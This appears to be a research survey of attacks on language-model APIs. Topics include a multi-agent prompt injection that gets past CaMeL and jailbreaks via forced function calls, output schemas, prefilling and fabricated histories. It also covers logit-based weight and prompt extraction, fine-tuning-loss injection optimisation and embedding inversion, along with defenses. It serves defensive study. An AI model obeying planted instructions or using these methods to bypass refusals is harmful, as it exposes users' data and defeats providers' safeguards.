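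CaMeL's protection can also fail when several assistants work together. In one experiment, a coordinating assistant fetched job applicants' details from a database and asked a second assistant to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Both used CaMeL, but the coordinator included the summary in its request. The second assistant's privileged model therefore treated an instruction planted in the database as if it came from its user, and the assistant also e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by making assistants pass data through a separate channel that the receiving privileged model can't read. After this change, no attack in the adapted AgentDojo succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that the interpreter can still fail to track a value's origin when untrusted data decides which branch of a program runs.

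### What the separation costs

Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that successful injections fell from 41.5% to zero, while completed tasks fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. These later measurements don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL has "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and to save computation they let the privileged model try three times instead of ten. By their account, the original CaMeL paper reported about 35% task completion, so the extra attempts would have recovered only a little of the loss.

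Peters-Gill and colleagues had less reason to make CaMeL look bad, since one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped invent it. They still found that it lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks for teams of assistants by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The separate data channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points across all five models and by less than one point for the strongest two.

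Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model plans before it sees any data. An ordinary assistant that finds something unexpected in a file can change its plan, but a CaMeL program can only take branches that the privileged model wrote in advance. In some runs, an assistant couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued with the wrong figures. The privileged model also needs the format of each function's output in advance, so developers must document every function more fully than usual.

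How much this matters depends on the job. A program written in advance can cover most of the few predictable things a food delivery assistant does. Debugging software is much harder to plan in advance, because a programmer rarely knows the next step before seeing the result of the last one. When Hu and colleagues completely cut off a coding assistant's privileged model from the bug reports, the assistant fixed none of the bugs.

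Less restrictive defenses reduce task completion less. *DRIFT* (2025), a defense that combines changing rules with isolating injected text, changed four 2024 models' completion rates on AgentDojo by between about −6 and +1 percentage points. Hu and colleagues had one model read the untrusted text and send short hints to a second model, which acted. With hints of at most 200 characters, the pair completed 62.9% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended assistant, and 0.1% of injections succeeded.

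That security depends on how hard it is to fit a persuasive attack into a short hint, and on a detector that screens each hint. When the researchers designed an attack against their coding assistant, it succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks. They retried each of the 11 five times and the attack never succeeded again, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports needs only one to work. The defended assistant also cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one.

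## Function arguments, output formats and prefilled answers

Function calling can also produce text that a model would refuse to write in conversation, because the caller receives the text as a function's argument instead of a reply. Callers get similar control by setting an output format, which restricts what the model may write, or by prefilling, which lets them write the beginning of the answer. All three methods work on an unmodified model. The attacker is normally the developer, since an application's end users usually can't define functions, set formats or prefill answers.

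### Why the form of an answer affects refusals

Models learn to refuse mostly from example conversations, where a refusal is an ordinary sentence. Providers don't publish how much of their safety training covers function arguments and fixed formats, but the experiments below suggest that it covers them less well than conversation. A fixed format can also leave no room for a refusal, since a model that has to output a number can't write "I can't help with that".

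Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training also acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and finishes 80% of the answers it begins, so the probability of a complete harmful answer is 0.008%. A caller who can guarantee the opening raises that probability to 80% without changing the weights. Callers can make the opening more likely by forcing a function call, ruling out the tokens of a refusal, or supplying the opening themselves.

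### Harmful text in function arguments

Pelrine and colleagues tried to jailbreak GPT-4 through its functions in 2023 and failed. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, argue that the earlier team should have looked for harmful text in the function arguments, where a model may already write it, rather than in the model's final reply. The developer's software receives those arguments before any function runs, so the attacker doesn't need a working function.

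Wu and colleagues defined functions whose arguments called for harmful text. They tested six models on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. A single attempt per request succeeded 85% of the time on average, from 58% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 98% on the open model Mixtral-8x7B. Allowing up to five attempts per request raised the average to 97%, and the paper's headline figure of over 90% is based on this setting.

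The researchers name three causes: weaker safety training for arguments than for chat, the caller's power to force a function call, and missing safety filters. They test the effect of forcing by letting the model decide whether to call the function, and they compare arguments with chat by putting the function's definition into an ordinary message. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Forced to call the function | Free to choose | Same text in a chat message |
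|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

For GPT-4o, forcing the function call seems to explain nearly all of the attack's success, since the attack worked on only one request in 50 when the model could choose whether to make the call. Claude and Gemini still complied with about a third of the requests when they had that choice, far more than in chat, which supports the idea that their safety training covered function arguments less well. But the comparison with chat is somewhat unfair, because a function definition is unusual in a chat message and a real attacker would write a prompt better suited to chat.

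The evidence on filters comes from Gemini, whose API checked both the model's input and output. The filter stopped 34% and 30% of requests in tests of two other jailbreaks, but none when the harmful text was in a function argument. A provider could close that gap by running its filter on schemas and arguments as well as messages, without retraining the model.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a short safety reminder. Putting it at the end of the function's description cut the attack's success rate to 10% on an older GPT-4 and to zero on the three models in the table. When the reminder was at the end of the user's message instead, GPT-4o still complied half the time. The provider would have to insert the reminder, because an attacker who writes the function's description has no reason to include it. The researchers tested it only against their original attack, not one written to counter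 it, and did not report how often it blocked harmless calls.

Providers can also stop callers from forcing a function call. Wu and colleagues warn that this makes applications harder to build, because the model may fail to call a function when the developer needs it. Anthropic has nevertheless removed the option from its newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both launched on September 1, 2026, reject requests that force a call, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same change for that model. Anthropic doesn't give security as the reason in either document, but the change removes the setting that mattered most in the GPT-4o experiment.

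### Newer models and invented histories

*Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for the 2024 attack and a new one on six commercial models. A model doesn't retain earlier API requests, so the developer's software sends the conversation's history each time, including any function calls. The new attack sends an invented history. The next table gives success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

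| Model | 2024 attack | New attack, one request | New attack, repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 79% | 91% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the 2024 attack well, but not the new one. The 2024 attack's 5% success rate may also slightly overstate the model's resistance, because the same attack succeeded 26% of the time on a second set of 50 requests. The new attack also needed few requests, averaging 1.37 on JailbreakBench.

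A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and Liu and colleagues counted 60 or more as a success. The new attack averaged 76.83. The researchers tested only whether models would write harmful text, not whether an attacker could make a real application act on it. They also excluded applications that keep their function schemas on a server that API clients can't reach.

Checking only the latest message can't catch an attack that depends on earlier turns. A provider can instead inspect the whole request or verify that the earlier turns are genuine. Anthropic now does some verification, to stop competitors from copying its models' reasoning. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that some Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next request. For certain models and accounts, the API rejects the request if anything before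 such a block has changed. This check protects only conversations that contain these blocks, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it prevents jailbreaks.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer who wants to load a model's answer into a database needs it in an exact format. Asking for the format in the prompt usually works, but the model may still add an extra sentence or leave out a bracket. Constrained decoding guarantees the format because the server chooses only tokens that fit it.

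A toy model has three tokens in its vocabulary. It receives a harmful request, and the output format allows its answer to begin only with "Sure" or "Yes".

| Token | Ordinary probability | Probability under the format |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.96 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The server sets the probability of "Sorry" to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.04. In general, if A is the set of allowed tokens, then

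p_A(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ_{s∈A} p(s | x) for t in A,

and p_A(t | x) = 0 for every other token. In practice, the server sets the logit of each disallowed token to minus infinity, which amounts to an extreme logit bias. It works out a new set A after every token, much as a compiler checks whether the next symbol in a program is legal.

The rescaling hides that the model gave every allowed token a low probability. The toy model gave "Sure" and "Yes" a combined probability of 4%, but the result would be the same if it had given them one in a million. If the format allows only one token at each step, the server in effect writes the text itself. The model also can't stop early, because the token that ends an answer is blocked until the format is complete.

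Most output formats are harmless. For example, a shop that sorts customer reviews may allow only the answers "positive", "negative" and "neutral". The model then cannot refuse, but none of these answers could hurt anyone. A format with a free-text field usually lets the model refuse in that field. The dangerous formats fix part of the text and leave the rest free. The fixed part can commit the model to a harmful answer, which it then completes in the free part.

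### Attacks through the format

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, call this a constrained decoding attack. They distinguish the "data plane" (the prompt and the reply) from the "control plane" (the format rules). A model can refuse an instruction in the prompt but not a format rule, because the server enforces the rule while the model generates its reply. Many safety filters check only the prompt, so they miss harmful text in the format rules.

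Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on five benchmarks of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained specific harmful content. In the simpler form of their attack, the output format contains fixed text. The table shows average results across the five benchmarks for three of the models. For the last column, Llama Guard 3, a small screening model from Meta, also read the schema.

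| Model | Plain request | Attack through the format | Attack with the schema screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 99.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 98.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 7.6% |

A more elaborate version worked on stronger models. Without any screening, its average success rate was 94.3% on GPT-5, 94.7% on gpt-oss-120b, 97.5% on DeepSeek-R1 and 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025, but they can't see what either company has changed since. They didn't test Claude because Anthropic's API had no comparable feature at the time, though Anthropic has since added one.

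The researchers also examined token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft. The model almost always refused a harmful request when asked directly. Asking for the answer in JSON roughly halved the probability of a refusal, even when the format contained nothing harmful. Adding fixed text to the format eliminated direct refusals, but the model was still likely to continue with something safe. This suggests that an unfamiliar format weakens refusals even when the model is still able to refuse. This evidence comes from a single model, and others may react less strongly.

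Screening the schema requires few resources, and the table shows how much it helps against the simpler attack. It isn't enough, though, because the elaborate version still succeeded 75.8% of the time on GPT-4o when another GPT-4o checked the prompt and schema together.

### Leaving room for a refusal

If constrained decoding prevents a model from refusing, the provider can restore that option. Zhang and colleagues suggest special refusal tokens that no output format can exclude, though they haven't tested the idea. Developers' software would have to handle refusals where it expected data, which would be inconvenient but manageable.

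Anthropic reports some refusals outside the answer, where the developer's output format can't block them. Claude Opus 5.5 runs with safety classifiers, which are separate models that look for prohibited content. According to Anthropic, when a request is declined, the field that records why the output stopped contains "refusal", and the response also includes the policy area concerned. This signal helps only if a classifier recognizes the request as harmful, so the model still needs to be able to refuse on its own.

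### Writing the start of the model's answer

A conversation sent to an API normally ends with the user's message. A caller who prefills also writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. The model calculates the next token in the same way whether it or the caller wrote those words. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as starting an answer with an opening brace so that it is likely to continue as JSON. But if the caller supplies the start of a harmful answer, the answer is already past the point where the model would most likely have refused.

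Zhang and colleagues compare prefilling with their own attack, which uses an output format. Both rely on a model's tendency to continue text coherently, but a format can specify text throughout the answer, while a prefill specifies only the opening.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested prefilling on open models with extra protection against harmful fine-tuning. One protection, TAR, trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks. The other, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The researchers started the model's answer to every harmful request with the same generic opening, which agreed to help. The table shows the share of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without and with this opening.

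| Benchmark | No extra protection | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 20% | 2% → 6% | 5% → 9% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 10% | 0% → 7% | 4% → 13% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 11% | 1% → 10% | 29% → 27% |

These effects are modest. Smaller models were often easier to attack, and on a SEAM-protected model with 3 billion weights the success rate rose from 3% to 20%. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 16% to 96%, but most of that comes from editing the weights to remove the direction associated with refusals, which an API customer can't do.

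Tests with a generic opening probably understate how well prefilling works. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of harmful answers, Llama-2 completed 42.1% of them. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but a model should be less likely to refuse after an opening taken from a harmful answer than after a vague promise to help. Kuo and colleagues also expect better openings to work more often.

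### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to recover from such openings, which made it far less likely to finish the harmful answer. In principle, this training should help wherever the caller controls the opening, as long as the format allows a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related defense called Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The model doesn't need to write a refusal, because it can fill the required format with something useless. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defense cut the success rate of the simpler format attack from 84% to 32%, and that of a strong prompt-only jailbreak from 82% to 6%. When the researchers combined the two attacks, the protected model still complied 78% of the time. The defense had little effect on how often the model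 produced valid output for harmless formats, so it seems worth having even though it can't stop a combined attack.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling

Anyone who runs an open model can supply the start of its answer, because they control all its input text. A company that keeps its weights secret can reject requests that do this. Anthropic once recommended prefilling to developers to skip introductions, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a model in character during role-play. Even then, prefilling was unavailable with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

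Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now says that the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Earlier models still accept one, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic lists among its current models. Developers can still add complete answers earlier in the conversation.

Anthropic says that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It acknowledges that developers had used prefills to get around unneeded refusals, and says that Claude now makes fewer such refusals. The withdrawal prevents attackers from prefilling the newer models, whatever Anthropic's motive was. But Anthropic recommends structured outputs, its feature for making answers follow a schema, to developers who used prefills to control the form of an answer. Those developers will rely more on output formats,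 so Anthropic has more reason to check the schemas they send.

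## What token probabilities and training losses reveal

Log-probabilities and training losses reveal more about a model than its replies do. Researchers have used these numbers to recover one layer of a model's weights, reconstruct hidden prompts and improve prompt injections.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

The last step in a typical language model is a matrix multiplication. By that point the model has turned the prompt into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state h. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

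z = Wh.

The model's width, d, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 logits are computed from 4,096 numbers, so they can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to measure the width of models whose weights they couldn't see.

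A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows how. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce three hidden states:

| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, 1) |

The last list of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. An attacker who sees only the right-hand column can discover this, and will find that every further list is also a combination of the first two, so the width must be 2.

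The attacker sends n prompts and uses the n resulting lists of logits as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden states, so the rank of Q (the number of independent columns) can't exceed d. Once n is larger than d, the rank stops growing and normally equals d.

Computers round their numbers, so real logits never fit such a pattern perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of Q, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. For the toy model these are 6.51, 2.37 and 0. For a real model, the singular values beyond the width are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker finds the width by looking for a sudden drop.

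The researchers tested this on six open models and estimated the width correctly to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Recovering the last layer

The same lists also give W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. If the attacker takes the first and last lists from the table as columns, the result is a matrix with rows (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 5) and (2, 1). This equals WG, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states (1, 0) and (2, 3). The attacker doesn't know G, and the logits can't reveal it, because for any invertible G

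Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h).

If a model has last layer W and hidden states h, a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h would produce the same logits for any invertible matrix G. Carlini and colleagues prove that for the usual transformer design, no attack based only on logits can determine W exactly. They suggest that attackers might narrow down G because providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so few versions of W would fit that format. Finding the right version is a very hard computation in general, and they didn't attempt it.

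### Recovering logits that the API doesn't return

No commercial API known to the team returned raw logits, but many returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let callers set a logit bias. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens per request.

Suppose R is the most likely token, and the attacker wants the logit of some unlikely token i. Adding a large bias B to token i moves it into the visible top few. With S as the sum of exp(z_s + b_s) over the vocabulary, the API then returns

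log p_b(i) = z_i + B − log S and log p_b(R) = z_R − log S.

The attacker doesn't know S, but it cancels when they subtract one line from the other:

z_i − z_R = log p_b(i) − log p_b(R) − B.

In the toy model, the logits are (2, 3, 5, 1), so the third token is the most likely. A bias of 6 on the fourth token raises its logit from 1 to 7. The API then reports log-probabilities of −0.149 for the fourth token and −2.149 for the third. The fourth is higher by 2, and subtracting the bias of 6 gives −4, the difference between the original logits of 1 and 5.

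This method recovers only the differences between logits. These are enough because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and measuring all logits relative to one fixed token keeps the rank at most d.

If the API returns five log-probabilities, each request reveals four new differences, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests. An attacker who only wants the model's width, d, needs to measure only slightly more than d tokens for each prompt.

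Hiding the log-probabilities makes the attack slower but doesn't stop it. With sampling randomness turned off, the attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes the model output token i, and that bias shows how far token i's logit was below the highest one. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible.

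### What the attack took from OpenAI's models

The team got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models. They recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, two small older models, and estimated what it would cost to recover the others.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
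| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. After allowing for the unknown matrix G, the recovered weights of ada and babbage were almost identical to the real ones. The team then deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently but published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities in February 2024, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and because corrupted API responses would add false dimensions. The guess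 is reasonable but unconfirmed, since OpenAI confirmed only the other team's unpublished widths, which were for different versions of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues also inferred from the width that the model probably used about 7 billion weights for each token, since most known models of that width do. This inference is weaker still. The model's total size could be much larger, because a model can contain many groups of weights and use only some of them for any one token.

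### One layer is not the model

Both teams extracted only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096), or roughly 2% of the model's weights. The other layers do nearly all the computation, turning a prompt into a hidden state, and an attacker with only W can't generate a sentence. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear and the rank argument doesn't apply to them.

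They also say that learning this layer has no immediate practical consequences. The result matters because it proves that an ordinary customer could recover one layer of a commercial model for a few dollars, though only up to the unknown matrix G. The width is a trade secret of modest value to a competitor.

Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak mostly useful. The set of all logit lists that a model can produce works as a signature, because two different models almost never share it. Users can therefore test a provider's claim that its model hasn't changed. If new outputs no longer fit the old signature, the provider has changed the last layer. If they still fit but the logits for the same prompt are different, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. An outsider could use the same check to catch a company selling someone else's open model as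 its own, though the company could avoid this by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Knowing the signature also reduces the number of requests attackers need later. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Attackers who know this need to measure only two logits. If the first two are 4 and 1, the others must be 5 and 7. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this cuts the requests needed for a full list from 20,000 to about 800.

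### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's probabilities for a single next token can reveal much of the text before it. That text may include a developer's system prompt containing business secrets, or other hidden text containing private data.

Researchers replaced one word with a synonym in the opening sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The model's token probabilities still differed slightly far from the change. The likely tokens soon looked the same as before, so most of the remaining evidence of the change was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in a reply.

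To recover prompts from these probabilities, Morris and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model on 2.33 million prompts paired with the probabilities they produced. Given new probabilities from Llama-2 7B, it reconstructed 27% of unseen prompts exactly. Many of its errors kept the form of the prompt but changed the names. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into a similar question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

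*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this by reading the probabilities at many successive tokens of the reply. This helps because a model often repeats or paraphrases its prompt, and some parts of the prompt don't influence the reply until later. The method is practical because, by the rank argument, about 4,600 log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo hold the same information as the full list of 100,277.

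The table shows the share of hidden prompts that three methods recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, uses no probabilities.

| Information used | Mixed instructions | Coding prompts | Requests from a safety dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

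System prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. On a scale where 100% means the recovered tokens match the hidden ones, the best method scored 88.9% on the mixed instructions but only 38.3% and 34.1% on two collections of system prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 50.7% and 43.7%. The researchers suspect that system prompts are harder to recover because chat models' training discourages revealing them. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was also harder to attack than Llama 2 Chat.

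These results come from open models, where probabilities take almost no effort to collect. The method doesn't carry over well to a model it wasn't trained on. It did worse than the text-only method when the target was Mistral 7B Instruct, so an attacker would need training data from the target. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, collecting 4,600 log-probabilities for each of 2 million prompts would take about 2.3 billion requests at four log-probabilities per request, and that covers only one token of each reply. A smaller training set might be enough, but nobody has shown that the attack is practical against a large commercial model.

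Returning fewer probabilities reduces what an attacker can learn about the input but doesn't eliminate it. Morris and colleagues found that their model reconstructed text poorly unless it was given almost the whole distribution. But an attacker may not need the exact text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes of the input that the query hadn't asked about.

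Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone, sampled without randomness. The text-only results in the table suggest that "foolproof" is too strong, and *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) even considers attackers who see a single reply. Developers are safest if they keep secrets out of the prompt.

### How APIs have changed

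Carlini and colleagues told every provider they knew to be vulnerable about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but the paper doesn't describe the changes exactly. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of the slower attack.

The most effective defense is to remove logit bias. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. The drawback is that honest developers use logit bias to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a few compromises:

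- The provider can replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which covers one of its main uses.
- It can refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.
- It can add random noise to the logits, at some cost to the model's usefulness.
- It can add fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is. The team disguised GPT-2 Small as a model with a width of 1,024.

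I think refusing the combination is the best of these options for most providers. Few developers need both settings in the same request, and the information at risk isn't valuable enough to justify breaking many applications.

By 2025, Cohere and GooseAI returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned the top 20, Google's Vertex AI returned an average over the whole reply, and some companies returned none. Some APIs had dropped logit bias by June 2025, but OpenAI's still offered it along with the log-probability of the most likely token, so the slower kind of attack remained possible. These settings can change with any new model, so developers and auditors should check the documentation for the model they use.

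### The training loss as a signal

Belkhiter and colleagues needed open models to optimize their function-hijacking strings, because the search depends on measuring how each small change affects the probability of the answer the attacker wants. Log-probabilities can provide this information for a closed model, which is another reason for providers to restrict them. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini also provided this information.

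For a prompt x and answer y, the training loss is −log p(y | x). The customer chooses both x and y, so they can use the loss to calculate how likely the model is to give any answer to any prompt, including answers it would almost never give.

A fine-tuning job normally changes the model, which would spoil the measurement. But Google let customers set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, as low as about 10⁻⁴⁵. At that rate the weights hardly move, so the reported loss describes the original model. Labunets and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the losses were identical for all learning rates between about 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³.

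The attacker in this study uses the loss to strengthen an indirect prompt injection. The search works as follows:

1. Surround the planted instruction with 40 extra tokens, 20 on each side.
2. Make 1,000 versions that each differ in one of the extra tokens, and submit them as a training file with the attacker's preferred answer to each.
3. Read the losses, keep the version with the lowest one, and start again from it.

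Google's service shuffled the examples, so a customer couldn't tell directly which loss belonged to which version. But it used the same order for every file of the same size, and the researchers could work out that order with only 7–8% of positions wrong.

The loss tracked the true log-probability almost exactly for long answers but was noisy for short ones. Even so, when the researchers used it to choose among ten candidates with short answers, they usually chose one of the best few, which is enough for a search that makes many small improvements.

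### How much the loss helped

Labunets and colleagues tested 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. They counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the injected instructions without mentioning that anything was odd. To isolate the effect of the loss, they also ran the search with random numbers in its place.

| Model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with the training loss |
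|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The difference between the last two columns, about 21 percentage points for both models, is the fair measure of what the loss contributes. The random search also does well because it tries many versions and keeps the most successful one, which an attacker can do without access to the loss.

Success depended on the task. Injections that tried to send the user to a fake password page worked only about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on Gemini 1.0 Pro, probably because Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Injections optimized on Gemini 1.5 Flash worked 89.0% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those from the random search worked almost as often, at 85.5%. The newer model therefore seems to have been easy to attack even without the optimization, perhaps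 because it followed all instructions more readily.

All the attacks together cost less than $10 because Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time. They were slow, since each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but that would hardly deter someone planting one injection on a popular web page. All these models are now several generations old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the signal doesn't depend on a weakness in a particular model, and any service that reports such a loss under the same conditions would provide it.

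### Google's fix and its cost to customers

The researchers reported the problem to Google in November 2024, and Google changed the Gemini API in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate to 10⁻³, so a job can no longer leave the model practically unchanged. It also raised the minimum batch size from one example to four, so customers can't match each reported loss to a single example.

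OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, while the researchers were testing its models. They hadn't reported anything to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change. OpenAI still allowed batches of one example in April 2025.

Labunets and colleagues doubt that restrictions on training settings are a good general solution. Customers need the loss to see whether training is working, and they need control over the settings because the best learning rate depends on the dataset and low rates can make training more stable. Shuffling the examples differently for every job would slow an attacker, but a job with only one example would still return that example's loss. Dataset screening may not help much, because an attacker can plant an instruction to do something that looks harmless, such as give a wrong answer about what a piece of code prints.

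Their argument is convincing against hiding the loss altogether, but less convincing against Google's fix. No honest customer needs a learning rate of 10⁻⁴⁵, since a model trained at that rate learns nothing. The larger minimum batch size could inconvenience customers with very small datasets, but most customers would barely notice it.

Providers could also report the loss only as an average over many batches. Honest customers mostly need to know whether the loss is falling over the whole job, and averages would still largely show that. Averaging would make it harder for attackers to compare nearly identical examples, as they need to do. Labunets and colleagues didn't test this, so it's unclear how much averaging would be enough.

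## Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can reveal the documents a company has stored, sometimes word for word, whereas token probabilities and training losses reveal information about a model or its prompt. An attacker who steals the embeddings can often use the API that produced them to turn them back into text.

### Why companies store embeddings

An embedding API returns a list of numbers, also called a vector, whose length doesn't depend on the length of the text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers, for example, and Mistral's mistral-embed returns 1,024.

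Document retrieval depends on a stored vector for each passage. Some companies keep these vectors in a database rented from a host such as Pinecone or Weaviate. They can send the host only vectors and no text, get back the ID number of the best match, and look up the passage in their own files.

That arrangement looked private because embeddings represent meaning, which suggests that they discard the exact wording, and because an API customer can't run the model backwards. A 2020 attack by Song and Raghunathan recovered only an unordered set of words. Seputis and Langerak (2025) say in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* that people have traditionally regarded sending embeddings instead of text as a way to preserve privacy.

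An embedding vector is large enough to hold the exact wording of a short text. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576 bits. The vector's size therefore doesn't force an embedding model to lose the wording, though the model may still lose it for other reasons.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that much of the wording does survive. If v = e(x) is a stolen vector, the attacker wants the text x̂ that maximizes

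sim(e(x̂), v),

where sim is the same similarity measure that retrieval uses. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, so the attacker can't try them all. The researchers' method, Vec2Text, searches in rounds:

1. A small language model, trained on pairs of texts and vectors, reads v and writes a first guess, x_0.
2. The attacker sends x_0 to the embedding API and gets back e(x_0).
3. A second model reads v, e(x_0), the difference v − e(x_0) and the words of x_0, and writes a better guess, x_1.
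4. The attacker embeds x_1 and repeats the correction until the guesses stop improving.

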